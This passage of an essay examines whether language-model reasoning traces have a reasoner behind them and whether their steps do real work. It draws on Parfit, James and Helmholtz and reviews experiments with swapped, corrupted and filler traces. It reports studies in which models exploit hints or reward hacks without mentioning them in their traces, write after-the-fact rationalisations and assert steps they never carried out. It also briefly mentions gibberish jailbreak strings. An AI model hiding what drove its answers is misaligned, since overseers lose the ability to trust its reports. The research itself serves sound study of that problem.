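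In *Experiences, Subjects, and Conceptual Schemes*, Parfit (1999) withdrew the claim that such a description could be complete. Quassim Cassam had pointed out that people have thoughts about themselves, and nobody can fully describe the content of "I am cold" without mentioning the person it is about. Parfit turned to imaginary beings who resemble us but have no concept of a person or subject. Where we would say that Tenzing climbed Everest, they would say that there was a climbing of Everest in Tenzing, which is their name for a sequence of events. A mountaineer among them might wonder, "Should this include a crossing of that ridge of ice?" They could report Ana's sum as a reading of the prices followed, in the same sequence, by an inferring that the change is £2.

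Parfit argues that this way of thinking would be coherent and no worse than ours. He also accepts that these beings would be subjects, even though they never thought of themselves that way. So an inference may have an owner even if people can describe it without mentioning one. Committee minutes, for example, often record a member's thoughts without saying whose they are.

Parfit leaves open whether a thought could lack a thinker. He suggests that it could if being a thinker requires something more than the thinking of one thought, and if a thought could occur without that extra thing. Persistence is a likely candidate, since people ordinarily think of a thinker as something that lasts. A process that began with the cost of the pens, ended with the change and left nothing behind might then be an inference without a thinker.

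Parfit's comparison with chess limits how isolated such an event could be. Except perhaps for White's opening, no move could occur on its own, because a move has to belong to a game. But the moves make up the game, which isn't a further thing behind them. In the same way, a state might count as the conclusion that the change is £2 only because of its place among many other states, with nothing apart from those states owning it. Chess games do have players, so the comparison doesn't prove that inferences can occur without an owner, only that depending on a larger whole is different from depending on an owner.

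### Which thoughts belong together?

Bernard Williams objected that impersonal reports leave out something reasoning needs. Davies, in *The Impersonal Formulation of the Cogito*, sets out his argument in a form that fits Ana's problem:

1. It is thought: the pens cost £8.
2. It is thought: Ana pays £10.
3. It is thought: the pens cost £8 and Ana pays £10.

Reports 1 and 2 can both be true while report 3 is false, because one thought might occur in Leeds and the other in Lima. Lichtenberg would have to add something like "at place A" to show which thoughts belong together. Williams found it natural to conclude that only a person's name, or something close to it, could replace this figurative "place". "It is thought" would then become "A thinks", and the attempt to do without a thinker would fail.

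Parfit replies that a life or a body could serve as the place. He suggests, for example, that a thought could be said to occur in the life that a particular body is now directly sustaining. Causes would then determine which thoughts belong together, but this works only if we can describe those causes without assuming a person. Parfit's example is "quasi-memory", an apparent memory that a past experience caused in the right way, whoever had that experience. A language model has no body of this kind, but a particular run of a computer program might play a similar role.

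Davies points out that thoughts can also remain separate within one person, since people often fail to draw even the simplest conclusions from what they think. A shopper may know that the pens cost £8 and that she handed over £10, yet leave without her change because she never put the two together. Adding her name to reports 1 and 2 wouldn't make report 3 true. In her case, as in the case of Leeds and Lima, the two premises never have an effect together. Williams was right that the premises of an inference must come together, but having a single owner doesn't guarantee that they do, and if Parfit is right, they may not need a single owner either.

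### Twelve men, three cards and a clerk

William James gave the best-known illustration of this need for unity in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). He imagined telling each of twelve men one word of a twelve-word sentence. However closely the men stand together and however hard each thinks of his word, nobody is conscious of the whole sentence.

James was attacking the theory that small mental units add up to larger thoughts. He argued that a hundred feelings side by side are still a hundred feelings, and that a feeling of the whole would be a hundred-and-first. In his view, things combine only by acting on something other than themselves, as muscle fibres pull together because they share a tendon. Some philosophers concluded that separate ideas must act together on a soul. James left that undecided and insisted only that the thought of the whole is a single new state. So the example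 of the twelve men supports the claim that a thought must be unified, but it doesn't show that a self has to unify it.

Suppose three people in a shop each hold a card. The sentences on the cards are "Ana wants twelve pens", "Three pens cost £2" and "Ana is paying with a £10 note". Together these support the conclusion that her change is £2, but nobody has drawn it. Then a clerk reads all three cards and says, "£2 change." The clerk has inferred the conclusion, because the three premises have acted together on one mind.

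The premises may not even need to come together in one mind. Without the clerk, the person with the first card could show it to the second person, who works out that the pens cost £8. The second then tells the third, who subtracts £8 from £10. Nobody has seen all three cards, but each person who took a step had the premises for it, and the answer depends on every card. Similarly, by the last line of a long sum, a pupil may have forgotten how she reached £8 and trust what she wrote. So each step seems to require only its own premises to be together.

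A language model is more like the clerk than like the people with the cards. Before each new token, attention can bring information from every earlier position in the text into one calculation, so the cost of the pens and the £10 can affect the same token. We can picture this as a queue of clerks who each read the question and everything on the page so far, add one word and go home. James's twelve men also have one word each, but these clerks have all read the words before their own, so the one who writes "£2" has the premises in front of her.

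But the clerk might read the whole page and write "£2" only because she remembers it as the price of three pens. The network's design allows the premises to act together but doesn't guarantee that they do.

James might also object that the network's calculation is only many separate multiplications and additions. He thought that a sum of separate things exists only for an onlooker, or as an effect on something outside them. In a model, the next token could be that effect. If it is "£2" because the cost was £8 and the payment was £10, the premises have produced it jointly, as muscle fibres jointly move a tendon. This would not give the model a conscious experience of the whole argument. But James suggested that many separate nerve events merge into one process before a person hears a musical note, so even in people the merging of causes may be distinct from the experience that follows.

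### Unconscious conclusions

The nineteenth-century scientist Hermann von Helmholtz proposed that people infer whenever they see. When light from a box of pens reaches the eye, the person sees a box at a certain distance without being aware of working out where it is. Helmholtz called the results of such processes "unconscious conclusions", in a passage quoted in Laukaityte and Colombo's *Inference in (neuro)cognitive systems*. Philosophers now call the processes subpersonal, because they belong to the visual system and not to the person as a whole.

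Laukaityte and Colombo want philosophers to accept this use of the word. They define inference as a transition from some representations to another. The transition must be open to rational assessment and occur in the context of information that matters to an organism. Inference in this sense requires neither language nor consciousness, and they think some artificial systems could make inferences. Some object that this confuses inference with association. They reply that a continuum runs from merely causal transitions to a person's conscious reasoning.

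Paul Bello, commenting on their essay, doubts that agency fits on such a continuum, because people can deliberately work with premises, whereas a subpersonal process only makes something "come to mind". Another commenter objects that if every system that turns inputs into outputs makes inferences, inference is no different from causation. The definition does exclude some transitions, such as a sneeze, which nobody assesses as rational. But Laukaityte and Colombo judge rationality partly by what is adaptive for an organism in its environment. A language model has no body to keep alive, so it is unclear what would make its step from £8 to £2 rational in their sense.

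Boghossian discusses an intermediate case from Hilary Kornblith. A frog will repeatedly suck up rolling pellets of birdshot as if they were flies. A nesting piping plover pretends to have a broken wing to lure predators away, but stops doing this for a particular animal once it learns that the animal is harmless. Kornblith counts the bird's use of past information as reasoning. Boghossian replies that mere associations, such as the depressed man's, can also depend on what a thinker's states represent. He thinks an inference must meet the taking condition as well.

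Wright (2013) argues in *Comment on Paul Boghossian, "What is inference"* that having an unconscious part of the thinker do the taking doesn't make that condition easier to meet. Suppose that a hidden state in the pupil's brain registers that her premises support her answer. If the state carries a general rule, such as "subtract the cost from the payment", her brain has to infer that the rule applies to Ana. If the state registers only that £8 and £10 support £2, her brain has to infer that judgement from something more general, because the pupil can do any number of such sums. Either way, each inference requires another, and neither a brain nor a person can complete an endless series of them.

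Wright concludes that philosophers should drop the taking condition. He proposes that someone infers when she accepts a conclusion for the reason that she accepts the premises. He compares this with a woman who wants a beer, believes there is one in the fridge and goes to the kitchen. Her desire and belief explain why she goes, and she doesn't also need to judge that they are good reasons for going.

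This makes subpersonal inference easier to imagine but doesn't show that any exists. Wright still regards inferring as something a thinker does, and he admits he has no analysis of what it is to accept one thing for the reason that one accepts another. He also denies that wants and beliefs can exist apart from a wider pattern. Someone who hardly ever acted on her supposed wants and beliefs, though she was free to, wouldn't really have them. He suggests that basic rules of inference have a similar role. If a state never led to any of the conclusions that "the pens cost £8" supports, there would be little reason to call it a belief about the cost. On this view, an inference can't be an isolated event like a flash of lightning, which fits Parfit's comparison with chess.

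### A proof in a hundred parts

An inference might also be spread over several people. Suppose a theorem depends on a hundred smaller results, and a hundred mathematicians each prove one. Nobody reads all the proofs. If an assistant staples the pages together, they may contain a complete proof, in the sense of something a computer could check. But if nobody has considered what the results jointly imply, the mathematicians are like the people with the cards, and nobody has inferred the theorem.

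Suppose that one of them, Cora, reads the statements of all hundred results and sees that they imply the theorem. She has inferred the theorem, but her premises are the results themselves, which she accepts largely because she trusts her colleagues. If she only had a colleague's word that the results imply the theorem, it would be less clear whether she had inferred it. Wright asks whether someone who accepts a conclusion this way, without carrying out the inference herself, has inferred it, and he leaves the question open.

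Once Cora's own inference is included, each step of the proof was taken by someone, although nobody took them all. The example therefore shows that a chain of inferences doesn't need a single reasoner, but not that an inference can happen without anyone who infers.

The mathematicians might still infer the theorem together. Merlo imagines a community of "poliselfists", who believe that every brain supports several selves and that thinking is something these selves do jointly. When a poliselfist notices a thought, she will say "We are thinking" but not "I am thinking". She doesn't mean that each self has the thought, or that the group is a further thing that has it. Similarly, several premises can jointly imply a conclusion that none of them implies alone. "They proved the theorem" could be true of the mathematicians in this sense, even though none of them proved all of it.

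Merlo uses the story to argue that introspection alone doesn't justify saying "I am thinking", because that step assumes that the poliselfists are wrong about what a thinker is. The story describes a way of thinking in which there are thinkers but no single one of them has the thought, though it isn't evidence that brains support several selves.

The comparison with the mathematicians only partly fits a language model, because each mathematician can infer something on her own, while no single addition or multiplication in a network is an inference. A single nerve cell in the pupil's brain doesn't seem to infer anything either. If inferring happens in the network or the brain, many parts do it together.

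### No self, no conscious thinker, no system

The claim that there is nobody behind Ana's trace could mean that there is no self behind it, no conscious thinker, or no system in which the premises bring about the conclusion.

Someone can infer without having a self. Hume, Parfit and Buddhaghosa were writing about human beings. If they are right that people have no self apart from their bodies and mental lives, the pupil has none either, yet she can still work out the change. A defender of the no-reasoner view who relied on their denial of the self would have to conclude that no human being has ever inferred anything.

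Whether there can be inferring without a conscious thinker is more controversial. Lowe, who says AI does "zombie" reasoning, holds that reasoning in the ordinary sense requires consciousness, while Laukaityte and Colombo hold that inference doesn't. Helmholtz's examples can't settle this, because the unconscious processes he described took place in conscious people. The same is true of the experiment in which people followed a logical rule after a premise flashed by too quickly for them to notice.

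Sometimes a person goes from one thought to another without being aware of the logical link between them. James doubted that such cases involve unconscious thoughts. He suggested that the person may have been conscious of the link for a moment and then forgotten it, or that a process in her brain may have connected the two thoughts without any thought of the link. In the second case, the process leads to the right conclusion although one of the premises never occurs as a thought. A model's step from £8 to £2 might be like this. Only an account less demanding than Boghossian's could count that as an inference.

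All of these accounts require a system in which the premises bring about the conclusion. The shop had no such system before the clerk read the cards, even though all three people with cards were conscious. Having such a system isn't sufficient for inferring, as the example of the till shows. But of the three denials, only the denial that there is any such system would establish the subject claim whatever consciousness turns out to require. That denial would be true of Ana's trace if the model had merely copied "£2" from the question. It would be false if the cost and the payment together led to the answer, whether through the written lines or by some other route inside the network.

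## Does it matter what the words in a trace say?

According to the work claim, if the cost and the payment did lead to Ana's £2, they did so without relying on the content of the written lines. Researchers can test this by changing the traces they train a model on. If a model that has learned to write irrelevant steps answers as accurately as one that has learned to write sound steps, soundness can't be what makes a trace useful to the model.

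### Mazes with checkable working

Traces in ordinary English are hard to check, so Kambhampati's group turned to mazes. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained models to find a path between two cells of a 30-by-30 grid. They took the traces from A*, a standard search algorithm, which scores each cell $n$ as follows and explores the cell with the lowest score next:

$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n), \qquad h(n) = |x_n - x_{\text{goal}}| + |y_n - y_{\text{goal}}|$$

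Here $g(n)$ is the number of steps from the start to the cell, and $h(n)$ is the number left to the goal if no walls are in the way. Suppose the start is at (1, 3) and the goal at (2, 5). The cell at (1, 4) is one step from the start and at least two from the goal, so it scores 3. The cell at (0, 3) is also one step from the start but at least four from the goal, so it scores 5, and A* explores (1, 4) first.

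The algorithm keeps an "open list" of cells it has found but not yet explored. It prints a "create" line when it adds a cell to the list and a "close" line when it explores one, and it stops when it closes the goal. These lines are the trace. A checking program can replay the trace and reject it if, for example, it enters a wall, closes a cell that isn't on the open list or leads to a different path from the one the model gives.

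The models had about 380 million weights, which is tiny by current standards, and were trained only on mazes. One trained on 500,000 mazes without loops. It solved 79.9% of new mazes of that kind, and 97.7% of those correct solutions followed valid traces. Another trained on 500,000 grids with randomly placed walls. It solved 56.2% of new ones, and 81.1% of those solutions followed valid traces. Correct solutions followed valid traces less often as the mazes got harder. In an experiment with a smaller training set, valid traces preceded 87.9% of correct solutions for mazes in the training range, but only 51.8% for the hardest.

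Puduppully and colleagues found the same pattern in computer-generated school maths problems, where a program can check whether each step uses the right quantities. They trained a model with 124 million weights on valid traces only. On problems with fifteen operations, the most it had seen in training, 0.5% of its correct answers followed an invalid trace. On problems with twenty-three operations, 31.6% did. In more than half of those invalid traces, the format and arithmetic were right but a step used the wrong quantity, so a reader could not see the error without going back to the problem.

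A correct answer therefore doesn't guarantee a sound derivation. But one wrong line makes a whole trace invalid, even if that line doesn't affect the result. A pupil who wrote "pencils" instead of "pens" halfway through Ana's sum would still get £2 from the numbers. So these figures don't show that the steps played no part in producing the answers.

### The working for a different maze

In a stronger test, Valmeekam and colleagues kept each maze with its correct path but swapped in the search trace from an unrelated maze. This is like teaching a pupil to copy out the working for a problem about train fares before she works out Ana's change.

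On mazes without loops, the model trained on swapped traces solved 83.3%, compared with 79.9% for the model trained on correct traces and 10.0% for one trained on paths alone. On grids with random walls, the model trained on swapped traces solved 89.1%, and the one trained on correct traces solved 56.2%. When the researchers repeated the random-wall experiment with different starting weights, the figures were 86.8% and 64.9%. None of the models trained on swapped traces ever wrote a valid trace.

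The researchers also mixed the two kinds of trace in a training set of 50,000 mazes without loops. Accuracy was high when the traces were all correct or all swapped, but it was only 64.7% with a quarter of them swapped, 61.8% with half and 60.0% with three quarters. They conclude that consistency matters more than correctness. Mixing also left the model with fewer examples of each kind, which may explain part of the drop.

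Reinforcement learning did not make the traces more meaningful. Using the same method as DeepSeek, the researchers rewarded the models for right answers on 10,000 further mazes. After this training, the accuracy of the model trained on swapped traces for mazes without loops rose from 83.3% to 99.5%, but its traces remained invalid. The accuracy of the model trained on correct traces for random walls rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of its correct paths with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

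The work claim is true of the swapped models, since their traces are unrelated to the maze they have to solve. This doesn't show that the models trained on correct traces ignore theirs. Similarly, if one pupil does sums on paper and another does them in her head while doodling, the second pupil's success doesn't show that the first makes no use of the paper.

The swapped models may have done better partly because a valid search is hard to write. The model trained on correct traces has to keep track of the open list for thousands of tokens, whereas a swapped model only has to write something that looks like a search. Across the test mazes, the correct-trace model for mazes without loops wrote at least one malformed line in 36% of its traces, compared with 10% for its swapped counterpart.

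### How a token can help whatever it says

It is still surprising that lines about an unrelated maze could raise accuracy from 10% to 83%. The structure of a transformer may explain part of this. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed. So when the model produces one token, it can do many calculations in parallel but only a limited number in sequence.

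Parity is a simple example. The task is to decide whether a string such as 10110100 contains an odd number of 1s. One method is to go through the digits in order and write down whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even:

| Digit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1s so far | odd | odd | even | odd | odd | even | even | even |

With 1 for odd and 0 for even, the rule for each new entry is:

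$$s_i = (s_{i-1} + x_i) \bmod 2$$

Each entry $s_i$ depends only on the entry before it and the next digit $x_i$. A model with 24 layers that answered at once and updated the entry once per layer would run out of layers after 24 digits. If it writes the entries down in a trace, it goes through all its layers again for each one, so a string of a thousand digits gives it a thousand passes. The trace also stores each result and feeds it back into the first layer for the next pass.

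Parity also has a shortcut, counting all the 1s at once and checking whether the total is odd. Other problems have no known shortcut like this. If someone swaps five cups around many times, the final arrangement depends on the order of the swaps, so counting them doesn't help. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) explain that a transformer that answers at once can't solve problems like this at every length, given a standard mathematical model of transformers and a widely held assumption about the limits of parallel computing. Writing a long enough trace before answering removes this limit.

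Each dot in a row of dots gives the network another position at which to calculate, so it might count the 1s in the first half of a string at one dot and those in the second half at another. But every dot goes through the same fixed number of layers, and a dot can't carry a result back to the first layer as the word "odd" does. Dots therefore let the network do more calculations in parallel, but not a longer sequence of them. A swapped trace is unrelated to the problem, so it should help in the same limited way.

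Swapped traces may also have helped during training. A trace taken from another maze is still a correct search of that maze, so a model that learns to write one gets practice with neighbouring cells and distances. Valmeekam and colleagues acknowledge that swapped traces keep some general information of this sort. The model trained on paths alone got much less of this practice.

A longer trace doesn't always mean a model is doing more work on the problem. One model was trained on mazes without loops. On similar mazes, the length of its traces closely followed the length of A*'s, but on grids with random walls the two were unrelated. On 100 grids where the start and goal lay in open space, the model solved five and often kept writing until it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens.

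### From dots that rarely helped to dots that do

Pfau and colleagues gave the first clear demonstration that a transformer could use meaningless tokens. They trained a model with 34 million weights to say whether a list contains three two-digit strings whose digits add up to a multiple of ten in each column, such as 10, 73 and 27. The model learned to solve the task perfectly with a row of dots before the answer, but failed without them. It learned to use the dots only when its training also included worked examples whose steps could all be done in parallel. Commercial models of the time, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, gained nothing from dots.

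Larger models now benefit from filler text without special training. Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, placed dots, numbers or letters between a question and the answer. This raised accuracy on chains of simple equations from 31% to 61% for DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion weights, and from 18% to 36% for Kimi K2, which is even larger. The gain was much smaller when DeepSeek V3 had to recall and add two numbers, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. The paper also cites Ryan Greenblatt's finding that 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34% on questions that link three facts.

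Brauer and colleagues could often read the intermediate values, such as the two atomic numbers, from the network's internal states at the filler positions. When they copied those states from one question to another, the second question's answer tended to shift towards the first's. The states at those positions were therefore helping to produce the answer, even though the text there was only meaningless dots.

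Success with dots doesn't show that written steps work the same way. When DeepSeek V3 solved equations with dots, the values emerged across its layers in the same order as when it answers immediately, but they were spread over more positions. When it wrote out its working, each value appeared in the network just before the model wrote it down.

### Where swapped traces stop helping

Valmeekam and colleagues repeated their experiment with Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-weight language model already trained on a large body of text. Puduppully and colleagues swapped traces between their school maths problems. The table compares the percentage of correct answers after each kind of training.

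| Model and test | Answers only | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze model, mazes without loops | 10.0 | 79.9 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, the same kind of maze | 99.7 | 100.0 | 98.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, mazes with long corridors | 78.2 | 99.3 | 76.6 |
| School maths model, up to 15 operations | 87.6 | 100.0 | 81.7 |
| School maths model, exactly 15 operations | 24.7 | 98.8 | 19.9 |

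Only the small maze model did better with swapped traces than with no traces. Valmeekam and colleagues compare their fine-tuned Qwen models with the original, which solved 1.3% of the mazes without loops. Training on swapped traces and training on answers alone both raised that score greatly, and by equal amounts. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that Qwen's earlier training may have included maze problems, leaving only the answer format to learn. Correct traces added 21 points on mazes with long corridors, a kind missing from the fine-tuning data. On cave-like mazes, however, the model trained on answers alone did best, with 61.5% against 53.4% for correct traces and 38.1% for swapped ones.

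The school maths results fit the theory of serial steps well. The model trained on swapped traces solved nearly every problem with up to four operations, which it could presumably work out within its layers. At fifteen operations it solved about 20%, not much more than the 15% it would have scored by always answering zero. Long problems require stored intermediate results, which a trace for another problem doesn't contain.

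In a related test, Puduppully and colleagues shuffled the tokens in the first part of each training trace. When they shuffled the first tenth of the sentences, the model did as well as one trained on clean traces, even on problems harder than any in training. With the first 30% shuffled, it still solved 75% of problems with fifteen operations. No trace passed the checker in either case, but the shuffled block still contained the names and numbers, and the remaining sentences were intact. When the researchers shuffled the whole trace, accuracy at fifteen operations fell to 5%. A trace may therefore be useless to a reader and still give the model information it needs.

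### Wrong facts and random digits

Kambhampati's group also tested models on questions in ordinary English. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) fine-tuned two language models, each with one to two billion weights, on correct answers that followed deliberately wrong traces. Each trace misidentified the type of question and cited the wrong supporting fact. In one test, a model was given a list of jobs and asked where else a person worked while employed at Haigazian University. It wrote that it needed a fact about the Royal Air Force College Cranwell, then correctly answered "History Museum of Armenia".

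 The same person held all three jobs, and the one at Cranwell was over years before the other two began.

Wrong traces did not consistently lower these models' accuracy, and Kambhampati and colleagues report that such traces sometimes raised it. But the models may not have needed a trace for such questions, and a wrong fact in a trace does little harm if the model can find the answer without it. On the questions about overlapping jobs, training on answers alone raised one model's accuracy from 6% to 60%.

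Experiments on a larger model gave a more mixed result. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, fine-tuned a model with 32 billion weights on 4,618 traces from a reasoning model. They damaged the traces in different ways and measured average accuracy on four mathematics tests:

| Training traces | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 56.7 |
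| Correct | 66.3 |
| Ending in wrong answers | 63.1 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| All steps in random order | 56.1 |
| All steps deleted, leaving the written solution | 49.5 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a trace matters and the content of its steps matters little. Kambhampati and colleagues cite the study in their support, but its figures support them less than its conclusion does. Correct traces added 9.6 points, and randomising 70% of the digits removed 4.3 of those points, almost half. The order of the steps is also part of a trace's content. Putting "So the change is £2" before the price of the pens changes the argument.

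A model trained on nonsense doesn't necessarily write the same kind of nonsense. This model could already do arithmetic, so it may have learned from the garbled examples when to check a step or start again, and then done its own sums correctly. But when every digit in the examples was random, it probably learned to write random digits in its answers too.

Reinforcement learning can widen the gap between the training examples and what a model eventually writes. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, trained a model with one billion weights on eight short examples containing wrong sums, such as "The sum of 655 and 115 is 26". They then rewarded it for right answers to school maths problems. It reached 69.3%, while a model that had started with thousands of correct solutions reached 60.7% and one that had started with no examples reached 35.0%.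 Misra and colleagues argue that the examples taught the model the form of a trace and that reinforcement learning taught it to reason. If so, the finished model had stopped relying on wrong sums to reach its answers.

*Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that traces written by a stronger model can be better training material than correct solutions written by people, even when the traces end in wrong answers. This result also needs careful reading, because such traces may contain many sound steps, and their style is closer to what the model in training already writes.

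In *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*, Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025) trained a model to recover from traces that began with a planted mistake. The model solved 41% of ordinary competition problems, but only 24% when the trace began with flawed reasoning. Even after this training, the content of the trace affected the model's accuracy.

### Traces as additions to the prompt

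Kambhampati and colleagues propose that a trace works as a learned addition to the prompt. For a task $T$, there may be some extra text $PA$ that makes the model more likely to solve it:

$$P\big(\text{Sol}(\text{LLM}(T + PA),\, T)\big) > P\big(\text{Sol}(\text{LLM}(T),\, T)\big)$$

Here $\text{LLM}(x)$ is what the model writes after the input $x$, and $\text{Sol}(y, T)$ means that $y$ solves the task. Training would then teach the model a function that finds a useful addition for each task:

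$$PA = f_\theta(T, \text{LLM})$$

The formula doesn't require the addition to make sense to people. As a precedent, they point to gibberish strings that make chatbots break their rules when added to a prompt. They call the idea speculative.

The inequality is true of any text that makes success more likely, including "Four threes cost £8" if the model uses the £8 to work out the change. So the hypothesis allows the content of a trace to matter. The second formula makes the addition depend on the task, so swapped traces, which are unrelated to the task, also fit it poorly.

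Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that the extra tokens may bring a problem closer to what the model saw in training. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought*, develop a mathematical theory along these lines. Suppose a model has learned to add, to multiply single digits and to multiply by ten, but has never seen 7 × 26. It can work through questions of the kinds it knows:

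$$7 \times 2 = 14, \quad 10 \times 14 = 140, \quad 7 \times 6 = 42, \quad 140 + 42 = 182$$

In this example, the trace makes the problem familiar through the content of its steps. If the model writes 15 instead of 14, it will get 192. Zhang and colleagues prove that the resulting error can stay within bounds, grow steadily or grow exponentially as the trace gets longer, depending on how sensitive each step is to earlier mistakes.

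### Short sums and long proofs

The experiments establish the work claim for models that write swapped traces and for answers that follow filler. They make it plausible for small question-answering models that cite the wrong fact and still answer correctly. They count against it for the school maths model on long problems, where only traces with relevant information raised accuracy much above guessing. Li and colleagues' results also count against it for the 32-billion-weight model, but less directly, because the researchers changed the training examples rather than the traces the finished model wrote.

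None of these researchers retrained a leading reasoning model on swapped traces. Puduppully and colleagues say their models are too small and specialised to support direct conclusions about such systems. To find out whether a finished model uses its own steps, researchers have to intervene on those steps, for instance by removing some.

The work claim may also be true of one trace and false of another by the same model. Ana's problem takes three short calculations, and a large model could probably do them all before it wrote a word. Its sentences about threes and pounds might then play no part in producing the answer of £2. But in a proof that takes thousands of dependent steps, a model with a fixed number of layers would have to write down some of its results to use them later.

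## Are the written steps the steps by which the model reaches its answer?

The lines of a pupil's written sum can report to her teacher how she got £2, faithfully or not. They are also working if she uses them to get the answer, for example by writing down £8 and then subtracting it from £10. Working can be a poor report, since a pupil who only jots "8" in the margin has explained almost nothing. A report can also be accurate even if the pupil didn't use it to get the answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, point out that a model's reasoning can be faithful even when it is written after the answer is settled.

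The work claim denies that the content of a trace is part of how the model works out its answer. Many studies of finished models have examined whether the trace is a faithful report of that process, partly because people use it as one. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *CoT Is Not Explainability*, estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought also treated them as a way to interpret a model. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, recommends viewing the trace as working rather than as a report. Its *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) compares the trace to a scratchpad that a model can use for tasks that need memory or planning.

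### Hints that go unmentioned

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, ran the best-known test of whether reasoning traces report what influenced a model's answer, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favoured one answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably influenced it, and a faithful trace would mention the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it. When training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they learned to do so, but their traces mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

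*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on twelve open-weight models. The traces mentioned the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of switched answers, depending on the model. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its earlier result. To explain the difference, Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that his criterion was looser. Even for the same 10,276 switched answers, one way of judging the traces found 69.7% faithful and another found 82.6%, so it is hard to attach much meaning to any single percentage.

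How often the traces mentioned a hint also depended on its type. They mentioned 79.4% of the hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 35.5% of those based on the model supposedly having given that answer before. Young also cites a study by Cornish and Rogers, in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time.

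Chua and Evans (2025) found in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* that reasoning models mention such influences significantly more often than other language models. They suspect that rewarding right answers encourages this. Pavel Izmailov, who worked on Anthropic's first reasoning models, told Quanta Magazine that he doubted reinforcement learning gives models any incentive to write faithful traces.

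A trace that leaves out a hint is incomplete, but its steps may still have led to the answer. Suppose a prompt adds that a professor thinks Ana's change is £3, and the model writes, "Four threes cost £7. So the change is £3." The trace omits the professor's influence, but the model may still have got the £3 from the £7. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) makes the related argument that researchers are wrong to treat every failure to mention a hint as unfaithfulness. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) list several ways a hint could act through a trace. For example, it might prompt one plainly illogical step or slightly bias many steps. They propose restarting the trace from different points to find out which happened.

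The earliest of these studies, by Turpin and colleagues in 2023, has the same limitation. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, reads it as a test of the view that the question affects the answer only through the trace. The results refute that view, because something in the question also affected the answer without going through the trace. They don't show that the trace had no effect on the answer.

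A written step can also affect a model's output without the model reporting it. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers planted lines in models' traces, such as an instruction to avoid naming Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups had adopted him. The planted lines worked as part of the scratchpad and changed the outputs, but the models' later accounts were wrong about this influence.

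### The same question the other way round

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful traces on ordinary questions that contain no hint. They asked each question in both directions. When they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, it correctly answered no in 198 of 200 attempts. In the trace printed in the paper, it compared the hemispheres of the two places. When they asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrongly answered no in 126 of 200 attempts. In one trace, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

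The researchers tested 4,834 pairs of questions. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and its mistakes matched a general bias towards yes or no on questions of that type. The share of unfaithful pairs was 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking.

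Arcuschin and colleagues think the leaning usually came first and the model then wrote an argument to fit it. They support this with signs of the leaning in the network's internal states before the trace began. They also consider another explanation, that the wording of a question affects which facts a model recalls. In about half of the unfaithful pairs, a typical model cited different facts in the two traces but argued in the same way. Each trace could then correctly report how the model reached that answer, even though the two contradict each other. This explanation doesn't work for the roughly 18% of pairs in which the facts stayed the same and only the argument changed.

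In a second test, they looked for bad steps behind correct answers to university competition problems. One problem asks for which $n$ there are positive whole numbers that satisfy:

$$2a^n + 3b^n = 4c^n$$

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, tried one set of numbers for $n = 2$, which failed. It then wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every $n$ from 2 upwards. The text contains no such examination. When shown this step in a new conversation, the same model called it invalid. The model may have recalled the answer, guessed it, or had some unwritten reason for it, and a reader can't tell which from the text.

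### Changing one step at a time

To find out whether a step is working, a researcher has to change it and see what happens to the answer. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, did this for traces that models had written for ordinary mathematics problems. The researchers, from Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, slightly altered the numbers in a step and then made the model answer at once. They gave each step $s$ a score:

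$$\text{TTS}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\big|P(y^* \mid C, s) - P(y^* \mid C, s')\big| + \big|P(y^* \mid C', s) - P(y^* \mid C', s')\big|\Big)$$

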